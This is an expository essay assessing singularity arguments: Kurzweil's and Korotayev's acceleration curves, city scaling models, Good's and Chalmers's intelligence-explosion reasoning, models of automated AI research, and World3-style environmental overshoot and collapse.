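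Whether people keep control by merging with machines depends largely on whether they remain the same people, and Kurzweil expresses more doubt about this in his essay than his conclusion suggests. He imagines having his neurons replaced one by one with artificial ones. At every step he feels like himself, and his friends agree that he is. But the result is the same as copying him and then killing the original, and he does not think a copy would be him. He also notes that the particles in everyone's body are constantly being replaced anyway, and he leaves the puzzle open. If a gradual merger replaces people, those who feared losing control will have lost it, even if their successors feel human.

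### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil estimates that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first runs at twice the rate of 2000 and brings 20 years of progress, the second brings 40 and the third 80. The tenth runs at 1,024 times the rate of 2000 and brings 10,240 years, for a total of 20,460 over the ten decades.

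Kurzweil evidently counted this way, because the same method gives exactly his other claim, that a century of progress will take only 25 years (20 + 40 + half of 80). The method overstates progress because it applies each decade's final speed to the whole decade. If the speed rises smoothly, the century brings about 14,800 years of progress, and the first hundred years' worth takes 30 years. In *Reinventing humanity*, he applied the same doubling to shorter periods. He equated the twentieth century with about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and expected the next 20 years' worth to take 14 years and the 20 after that only seven.

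No year is special on an exponential curve, so someone in 1900 or 2100 could use the same arithmetic to predict a coming singularity. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the break exists only from our present, limited point of view. He uses "singularity" to name the threshold on this smooth curve where progress outruns unaided human understanding, and no quantity becomes infinite there. He also thinks people can already say meaningful things about life beyond it, so he does not treat it as a prediction horizon. In his account, only people who decline to merge with machines lose control.

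It is also unclear what a year of progress is. Calculations per second per dollar are measurable, but Kurzweil claims that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade, and deciding what counts as a paradigm shift takes judgment.

### Milestones from the Milky Way to the internet

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted such shifts across all of history. Each point on his "Countdown to Singularity" charts is an event, and its height shows the time until the next one. One version starts with the Milky Way 10 billion years ago, followed by life on earth 4 billion years ago, stone tools 2.2 million years ago and farming 11,000 years ago. It ends with the steam engine, the transistor and the internet. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades, and on logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line, a pattern Kurzweil called exponential.

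Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, showed that it is hyperbolic. Andrey Korotayev, who works at HSE University in Moscow, divided one by each gap to get a rate of major shifts per year. The best fit was

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the year. The formula accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation, against 28 percent for an exponential. It gives about one major shift per century 200 years before 2029, one per thousand years 2,000 years before, and one per billion years 2 billion years before. Put another way, each shift uses up about half of the time that is left, so infinitely many would have to fit in before 2029. Kurzweil had drawn a curve with a true finite-time singularity without noticing, although his book has a textbook picture of one a few pages later.

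Korotayev repeated the exercise on a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked from entirely different sources, most of them Russian. Only one event has more or less the same name and date on both lists, yet the second formula is nearly the same as the first and gives a singular date of 2027. Korotayev reads the singular dates as a turning point and does not expect anything to become infinite, because population left its own hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before its singular date. For the same reason, he believes that technological change has already begun to slow down.

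### Does choosing the milestones produce the curve?

The dates in the chart that Korotayev analysed came from Modis, who acknowledges their weaknesses. Modis collected fifteen lists of turning points, of which only twelve were independent. Of the other three, one came without dates, which he added himself, and one consisted of his own guesses. Another source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. He pooled 302 events and averaged the dates in each cluster, which puts the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs about 11 million years too late. He also assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Together, these choices make shorter gaps mean greater change by definition.

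Modis's most serious doubt is that people know more about recent events, and fewer distant ones still stand out, so a list made in any period will be crowded near its end. When someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone will have heard of Facebook in a thousand years. He thinks this bias alone could explain the apparent acceleration.

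This objection is stronger than Modis makes it. Korotayev's chart compares the gap after each milestone with the time left until the singular date. The next milestone always comes before that date, so the gap is always shorter than the time left. If someone chose events haphazardly, so that each gap used up anything from a third to nine-tenths of the time left, the points would still fall in a band a factor of three wide around a line that rises a hundred-millionfold. Much of the impressive fit is therefore automatic. The real points are more regular than that, but Modis sorted his events into time periods that get longer the further back they lie, which tends to space the clusters evenly on a logarithmic scale.

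Korotayev had the same doubts about the choice and dating of the milestones, and says that most historians do. He changed his mind when two lists with no source in common produced almost the same equation, which also matched von Foerster's equation for population. The agreement between the lists is a fair reply to the suspicion that one person picked events to suit a theory. It does not rule out a bias shared by the two compilers, who were both looking back from around the year 2000.

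The date has even less support than the curve. A gap of 200 million years that began 400 million years ago fits a singularity in 2029 as well as one a million years from now, so only the last few milestones, from about the Industrial Revolution on, can determine the year. Earlier attempts with other methods and lists of milestones gave quite different dates. Panov got 2004 from his own list, another Russian researcher got 1981, and in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams got 1921 by one calculation and 2025 by another.

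Modis also used his milestones to make forecasts. If change kept accelerating, the next ones were due in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. If change followed an S-curve, the next would arrive around 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the first three had appeared, and suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The progress of AI since then looks like that milestone arriving early. It still does not fit the accelerating forecast, but Modis had warned that the accelerating curve's date could easily be off by more than twenty years, so the missed milestones are not decisive evidence against it.

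### Cities that must keep inventing

A model of cities reaches a finite-time singularity without relying on a list of milestones. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo, West and colleagues (2007) found that wages, economic output and patents grow roughly as N^1.2, where N is a city's population. A city with twice the people therefore has about 2.3 times the output, or 15 percent more per person. Crime and disease rise in the same way. Roads and electrical cables grow only as about N^0.8, so a larger city needs less of them per person. The researchers attribute the extra output to social contact, because each person meets more people in a bigger city.

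From this they built a growth equation, which Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, restate as

E dN/dt = Y₀N^β − RN.

Here Y₀N^β is the city's total resources. Each resident takes R to maintain, and whatever is left over goes to adding new residents, who take E each. If the exponent β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses up all the resources and the city stops growing, as an animal does. If β is above 1, the surplus per person rises with size, growth speeds up, and N becomes infinite at a finite date. An article from the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, calls that outcome impossible and reports West's suggestion that the city would instead crash and everyone would go back to hunting and gathering.

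A major innovation can prevent the crash by changing the constants in the equation, which moves the singularity to a later date. But the time until the next singularity is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so it shrinks as the city's population N grows. With β at 1.2, a city 32 times as large has half as long. Each major innovation therefore has to come sooner after the last, and Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that innovation must keep accelerating to sustain growth.

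The equation does not produce these innovations. The modeller restarts the curve before it reaches infinity, so the model shows when an innovation is needed but gives no reason to expect one by then. Each time a city's population doubles, however, its patent output rises by about 130 percent, while it needs major innovations only about 15 percent more often. On those numbers, cities should easily innovate fast enough, unless each major innovation takes much more work than the last or people need a fixed time to adopt it. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves also depends on a replacement being ready when the old method reaches its limits. His evidence is that this has happened at least four times in computing.

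The equation has two other weak points. It assumes that every surplus brings more residents, an assumption that failed for world population once people grew rich. It also takes an exponent from a comparison between cities and applies it to one city as it grows. *Scaling trajectories of cities* tested that step in Sweden. Wages rose faster than population as the larger cities grew, but the exponent over time differed from the one between cities, and the effect was not reliable in places with fewer than 75,000 people.

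Wong and Bartlett extend the model to a civilisation that the internet has joined into a single global city. The intervals between necessary innovations shrink until they are shorter than the time it takes to innovate, and missing one innovation is enough to cause a collapse. Wong and Bartlett call this asymptotic burnout. They think a civilisation can avoid it by recognising the danger in time and choosing stability over growth.

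Wong and Bartlett calculate that a civilisation with β between 1 and 2 could in principle keep escaping for ever, while above 2 the intervals between escapes add up to a finite total, so there is a last possible date. The threshold of 2 holds if the population grows by about the same number in each cycle. If it grows by the same factor each time, the total is finite for any β above 1, and even today's cities would face a last possible date. They speculate that β could rise past 2 if exchanges between artificial agents come to outweigh those between people.

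## The case from machines that do research

If wealth could buy machines that invent, the feedback that once drove population growth could start again. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that such machines would invent better machines.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has five steps:

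1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any person.
3. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself.
4. The better machine is also a better designer, so the step repeats.
5. The gains add up until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition, but Gizmodo prints the sentence in full.

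Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition. Most of Good's paper is about step 1, including how a machine might represent meaning and retrieve information. He thought someone would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also guessed that it would have to be "ultraparallel", which fairly describes the chips that run AI today.

Steps 4 and 5 produce the explosion, and they are the weakest steps. A machine could be better than its designer at most things but no better at designing machines. Even if each machine designs a better one, the gains may shrink and add up to little. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the first, the third is 5 percent more intelligent than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Then no machine in the series would be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

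Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean all this mainly as a warning. In an earlier sketch, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine as intelligent as a small lizard, then paying many times more for one with the potential of a human baby, and slightly more again for one with the potential of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

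### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument so that opponents have to say which premise they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI+ will follow soon after AI (within decades), and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+ (also within decades). Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to.

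Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Copying a brain more accurately gives no more intelligence than the brain had. Machine learning can give more, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers calls such a method extendible. Developers make today's AI systems by machine learning, which supports his premise that AI will come from an extendible method.

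The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument, which Chalmers says rests on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that diminishing returns could break it, as in the series that stalls at 21 percent. He replies that small differences in ability seem to lead to large differences in results, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing of the kind. This example shows that ability matters a great deal at one moment in history, when certain ideas were there to find, but it doesn't address whether each new idea is harder to find than the last.

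Chalmers gives a better reply when he weakens the thesis. It then has to hold only for one type of system, and for enough generations to get far beyond people, rather than for every possible mind or forever. The argument also needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it, rather than a single thing called intelligence. He says it is an open question whether scientific skill or wisdom would rise with programming skill.

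Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide not to build a successor. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might build AI+ first.

He also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and machines as intelligent as people take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the machine researchers think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them one year, and the following two take six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, although no machine becomes more intelligent. The argument is weakest in assuming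 that each doubling takes the same amount of work.

The simplest equation for Good's argument makes a similar assumption. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, AI improves at a constant percentage rate as long as people do the engineering. Once AI matches them, it takes over the engineering and its growth becomes hyperbolic. If AI improves by 59 percent a year and people start a hundred times ahead, AI catches up after ten years, and its level becomes infinite a little over two years later. The equation doesn't include ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

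### Copying the researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the strongest current statement of the case, and it addresses that difficulty. Its 22 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They start from the premise that a company can copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel as soon as AI can do the work at all, rather than assuming a single machine of godlike ability.

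Only thousands of people now do research at the leading AI companies. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could produce 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives 2 million to 200 million researchers. The figure assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. It might well need more if harder problems take longer chains of reasoning, but even a hundredth of the central estimate would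 be 200,000 researchers.

These workers then help to build better AI, which makes the workforce larger, faster and more skilled, and the loop repeats. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put a better program to work almost immediately, while new chips need factories that take years to build.

Automation would therefore cause a jump in the pace of research when the extra workers arrive, and the loop might then accelerate it further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, treats these effects separately, and only the second depends on diminishing returns being weak enough. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from the growing number of workers. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total thinking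 done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI's contribution is comparable to people's, overall research effort must surge, and they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. But much of AI's current growth comes from companies buying more chips, and that spending cannot keep multiplying for ever.

### What decides whether the loop speeds up

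The standard model has one equation, which economists developed to describe how ideas accumulate:

dS/dt = c S^(1−b) L^a.

Here S is the level of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra workers help. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if a is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, c L^a / S^b. If b is 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate halves every time the software doubles.

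When AI does all the research, L is no longer fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so L grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate varies as S^(a−b). Whether each improvement makes the next come sooner therefore depends on the ratio r = a/b, called the returns to research effort. It measures roughly how many times the software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling takes less time. The condition that r exceeds 1 is a quantitative version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

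If b = 1 and r = 1.5, the growth rate rises with the square root of S, and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the whole infinite series takes about 41 months. With b still 1 but r at 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before. Progress never stops, but after the same 12-month start, the tenth doubling takes three and a half years.

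| Returns to research effort | Software doubles | 32 times better | About 1,000 times better | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0.8 | month 12 | 6.7 years | 20 years | grows for ever at a falling percentage rate |
| r = 1 | month 12 | 5 years | 10 years | steady exponential growth |
| r = 1.5 | month 12 | 2.8 years | 3.3 years | infinite at about month 41 |

Real software cannot become infinitely good. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems must be solved in sequence, so extra workers do not help, and that hardware can only run so fast. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, because a fixed set of chips has some best possible program. The acceleration therefore ends before the singular date, and the important question is how much the software improves first. If r stayed at 1.5 for five doublings and then dropped to 0.8, the software would become 32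 times better in under three years, and progress would reach almost six times its starting speed before it began to slow.

### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. The ranges with a 90 percent probability of containing the true value are much wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

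Chan and colleagues use these results to project how fast an explosion could go. Averaged over the three areas, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing needed to train a model. After eight or nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. With these numbers the equation becomes infinite two months later, so the projection ends close to the point where the equation must fail.

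The value of a is suspiciously high. At 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists normally assume that a cannot exceed 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Historical data give a better estimate of the ratio of a to b than of either number alone. If a is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast. The projection also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the initial jump from thousands of researchers to millions, which would shorten the time. Nobody has tested the equation on so large a jump, and economists have mostly checked it against growth of a few percent a year.

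Chan and colleagues acknowledge other problems with the estimates. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by who had published papers in a field, which leaves out progress that came from neighbouring fields. They measured how efficiently developers train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently trained models run. Companies were also buying far more computing power throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from the added hardware, which would make r too high. Other problems could make the estimates too low. They leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and they assume that enough mediocre researchers can match one genius. If a genius finds things that no number of mediocre researchers would, better AI is worth more than the estimates allow.

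### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues list four frictions, the first of which is diminishing returns, which r measures. The other three would slow the loop even if r were well above 1.

Research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training. Ho and Whitfill themselves calculate that accounting for computing power could bring the effective r below 1, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests this constraint on figures from four AI laboratories. There may be too little internet text to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly have models generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that work. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and AI research involves a lot of both. In biology, checking an answer may require waiting for laboratory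 experiments.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, as some tasks are in the wider economy, and research would then go only as fast as people could do them. Chan and colleagues cite economic modelling in which fast enough automation overcomes this limit, but they have no data on which tasks would be left.

The last friction is training time. A large run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it. In the 17-month projection, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months. To keep that pace, developers would have to improve models without retraining them, make training much faster, or get several doublings out of each run. Chan and colleagues mention the first two possibilities and say that nobody knows what their limits are.

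### The shapes a run-up can take

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks this waiting time is the most neglected part of the subject. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls it the generation time, meaning the time between one AI system and the successor it helps to build.

In the standard equation, improvement is continuous, and every slight gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, a new model starts to help only after it arrives. Suppose AI capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its capability, so that successive generations reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. Written as a continuous equation, this is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But if each generation takes a year, capability is about 3 million after five years and finite at every later date, because any period contains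 a limited number of generations and each one adds a limited amount.

A finite-time singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If generations take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and the total gain is infinite even if each adds only a fixed amount. If generations stay above some minimum length, even enormous gains per generation do not reach infinity in finite time. Solomonoff's speed explosion works because faster machines shorten each generation.

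Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring the generation time close to zero. Designing a better program to run around a model may take seconds, but a better main training run takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. The quick improvements change only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out. He therefore expects growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite at a finite date. In his sketch of how this might go, AI capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI does more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When generations cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally it levels off.

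The level at which an intelligence explosion would stop is also uncertain. Ord lists four possible stopping points: the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data, or whatever design the first self-improving system had. Writers on the subject often assume that the explosion would continue past these to the limits of intelligence itself, ending with something close to a perfect reasoner. If it can stop earlier, two explosions could end at quite different levels.

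His analysis also implies that an explosion would be hard to recognise while it was happening. Some measure of AI capability could rise by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and continue that pattern for ever without a singularity, though many people would expect one. Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on how the loop behaves later. Some measures can even become infinite without an explosion in capability. A machine that stops making mistakes on a set of tasks has an infinite average time between mistakes, although it has only gone from, say, 99 percent correct to 100.

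None of this is reassuring, and Ord does not claim it is. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Efficiency and capability

Good's 1962 machine was supposed to design a successor that was both larger and far more economical. The standard model merges size and economy into a single quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, argues that this hides a condition. He points out that the model requires some number of first-year computer science students to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and he finds this implausible.

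In his own model, research consists of many tasks, all of them needed. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but research is still limited by how fast people do theirs. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same number of AI workers is spread over all of them. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Each has its own returns to research effort, and the lower of the two determines whether an explosion happens.

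He put the returns for efficiency at 1.07. The efficiency of AI software grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, only slightly faster than the number of researchers at leading laboratories, which grows by a factor of about 2.4. His estimate relies mainly on the cost of running models, the measure that Chan and colleagues said was missing.

Capability comes out much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli derived it from the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50 percent success. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46 percent of the growth to software. He then estimated how research divides between short and long tasks, and concluded that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. This step is the weakest part of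 the calculation, because he inferred the division from 96 test tasks, the longest of which take about 16 hours according to Ord, and extended the pattern to projects lasting months. Ord also warns that the horizon could become infinite without AI matching people at other kinds of thinking.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49 percent produced an explosion. He stresses that this is not a probability, because the inputs come from past AI development and he chose the ranges himself. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments and training. The more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations, so it is the likelier bottleneck. Researchers also know the least about efficiency, and published estimates of its growth differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occurred in 85 percent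 of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

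## The case from environmental overshoot

Unlike an intelligence explosion, the environmental version of the singularity thesis does not need growth to speed up. Von Foerster's pessimists had feared depleted resources and a poisoned biosphere without explaining how these would end growth. Meadows, Randers and Meadows (1972) set out to explain how in *The Limits to Growth*, using a computer model called World3. The Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business leaders, had commissioned the study from their team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

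### How World3 works

World3 tracks stocks, such as the number of people or machines, and the flows that change them, such as births and investment. Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer, had developed this method, called system dynamics, to study systems in which causes and effects form loops. The model runs from 1900 to 2100 and does not divide the world into countries. It has five connected parts: population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution.

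Two loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines, some of which go into new factories. Population and industry grow exponentially as long as births exceed deaths and new machines are built faster than old ones wear out. Industry also supplies farms with tractors and fertiliser and pays for schools and hospitals, so people live longer. As people get richer they want fewer children, although in the model this takes a generation or two.

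Growth also causes the effects that eventually stop it. Industrial output uses up non-renewable resources, and once the rich ores are gone, each tonne of metal takes more machinery to extract. Industry and farming release pollution, which shortens lives and harms crops if enough of it builds up. A growing population needs more food from a limited amount of land.

In the "standard run", Meadows and colleagues assumed these relationships would keep working as they had since 1900. The model roughly reproduces history up to 1970, when 95 percent of the resources available in 1900 remain. After that, industry has to put more and more of its machinery into mining, which leaves too little to replace what wears out. Industry shrinks, and so does farming, which depends on it for fertiliser and fuel. Population rises for a while longer because so many people are young, and then falls as hunger and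 poor medical care raise the death rate.

The team had assumed enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, and 95 percent were left. But if use grows by 3 percent a year, a 250-year supply lasts only 72 years, and doubling the supply extends that to only 93.

### Why delay produces overshoot

World3 contains many of the delays that carry growth past a sustainable limit. Children take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for as long as 70 years after couples start having only two children. A pollutant may take decades to pass through soil, water and food before it makes anyone ill. According to a calculation in *The Limits to Growth*, if the world had begun phasing out the insecticide DDT in 1970 and stopped using it in 2000, the amount in fish would have kept rising for 11 years and would not have returned to its 1970 level until 1995.

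Suppose people's use of a renewable resource, such as groundwater, grows by 3 percent a year, and a response takes effect 20 years after use crosses the sustainable limit. By then, use is 1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81 times the limit. If people then cut use by about 3 percent a year, they need another 20 years to get back to the limit. Over those 40 years, their use beyond what nature replaced adds up to more than 14 years of sustainable use.

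The growth rate and the delay determine the percentage by which use overshoots the limit. With growth of 1 percent a year, the same delay takes use 22 percent above the limit, and with growth of 3 percent and half the delay, use ends up 34 percent above it. A higher limit doesn't change the percentage. If the limit were twice as high, use would reach it 23 years later and still end up 80 percent above it, with twice as much to cut. Overuse may also damage the resource. If that lowers the limit by 1 percent a year, use ends up at more than twice what the resource can then supply.

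The figure of 80 percent assumes that nobody reacts at all before use crosses the limit, and an early warning makes a great difference. In ordinary logistic growth, x slows down as it nears its ceiling K. If people instead respond to the size that x had 20 years earlier, the equation becomes

dx/dt = ax(t)(1 − x(t − 20)/K).

When a is 3 percent, x passes the ceiling by only about 3 percent and then settles back, because people have been slowing its growth for decades, though always a little late. Supporters of the environmental version therefore have to show, beyond a delay, that the warning itself comes late or that people ignore it. That is plausible for a pollutant whose harm appears long after its release, but less so for a metal, whose price tends to rise as good ores run out.

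### Lifting the limits one at a time

Meadows and colleagues expected readers to reply that technology would raise the limits, so they ran the model again with better technology:

| Change to the model | What stops growth before 2100 |
| --- | --- |
| None (the standard run) | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts their use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
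| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
| The same, with crop yields also doubled | Pollution |
| Recycling and pollution control as above, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Shortage of food, a decade or two later |
| All of these together | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution at once |

*The Limits to Growth* concluded that technology alone only lets growth continue until it reaches the next limit. Its model stayed stable when population and industry also stopped growing. If births matched deaths from 1975 and investment only replaced worn-out machines from 1990, average income settled at about three times the 1970 world average. A milder version, in which couples wanted two children and had perfect birth control, also kept the model stable, but with a larger population. The same milder policies failed if they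 began in 2000. During the 25-year delay, the model used about as many resources as it would have used in the 125 years to 2100 with the earlier start.

The technologies in the table improve once and then stay the same. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter offsets two doublings of output, which take 47 years at 3 percent annual growth. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any single improvement, so these runs do not show what would happen if technology kept improving as fast as industry grew. The third edition of *Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004) includes a scenario in which technology improves by 4 percent a year. It ends in a moderate decline, because the technology becomes expensive, but not in collapse.

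Meadows and colleagues denied that they were forecasting. They wanted only the sort of knowledge about the world that lets anyone predict that a ball thrown upwards will slow, stop and fall, without knowing where it will land. They trusted each model run only up to the point where growth ends, because people would surely change their behaviour during a collapse and the model leaves out such changes.

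World3 gives only limited support to the singularity thesis. Meadows and colleagues wrote that if people let things take their course, the likely result is "an uncontrollable decrease in population and capital". World3 produces the decrease, but it cannot show that the decrease would be uncontrollable, because it does not model how people would respond. The team thought people still have control before the limit is reached. The Club of Rome's page on *The Limits to Growth* describes overshoot from slow decisions as easy to solve if society decided to act.

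### Why knowledge might not arrive in time

Kurzweil's successive S-curves depend on people finding a new method whenever an old one reaches its limit. Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, asked in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000) whether societies can reliably do this. He used "ingenuity" to mean the ideas people apply to practical problems. These ideas can be technical, such as a new crop, or social, such as a workable market or court. He thought social ingenuity matters more, because without good institutions few people develop new crops and even fewer get to plant them.

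He argued that the need for ingenuity grows as populations rise, resources run short, and the systems people depend on become faster and more complex. The supply of ingenuity may not keep up. Some scientific problems are hard, and scarcity can make social problems harder to solve, since groups that fear losing their share fight to block reform. A water shortage, for example, makes a fairer system of water rights more necessary but also gives the farmers who hold the old rights more reason to resist it.

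Homer-Dixon did not think every society would have too little ingenuity, and he worried most about poor countries with weak institutions. His idea is hard to test because ingenuity has no unit. Observers usually learn that a society had too little only after it has failed to solve a problem, and by then they can attribute any failure to a shortage of ingenuity. Still, his idea counters the common optimistic argument that machines will invent solutions. Such machines might supply plenty of technical ideas, but people would still have to agree on how to use them, and faster change would leave them less time to do so.

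Joseph Tainter, an American anthropologist, doubted that more problem-solving helps indefinitely. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists, rules and infrastructure, which all take labour and energy to support. Societies use the easiest and most effective solutions first, so each later addition tends to bring less benefit for the same labour and energy.

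Suppose each new layer of administration uses 10 units of a society's resources a year. The first layer brings 50 units of benefit, the second 25, the third 12.5 and the fourth 6.25. The total net benefit rises from 40 to 55 to 57.5, then falls to 53.75 with the fourth layer. The society may add that layer anyway, because it must respond to a new crisis and nobody wants to dismantle the earlier layers. Eventually it has no reserves left for the next shock, and some of its members would be better off without the administration. Tainter defined collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, which he found in past societies such as the western Roman Empire.

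In Tainter's account, a new source of energy or a major innovation can raise the returns on complexity again. His argument therefore shows only that a society must keep finding such gains to avoid collapse, not that collapse is inevitable. An intelligence explosion depends on a similar condition, since it fails if each improvement takes too much more work than the last. Tainter and Good disagree about how far problem-solving can sustain further problem-solving.

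### Economists and the missing prices

The economist William Nordhaus attacked the new method in a 1973 article, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He focused on Forrester's 1971 model, which World3 extended. Nordhaus argued that none of the model's relationships came from real data, and that it left out technological progress and people's ability to replace a scarce resource with another. He found that simple changes to these assumptions led the model to project a very different future.

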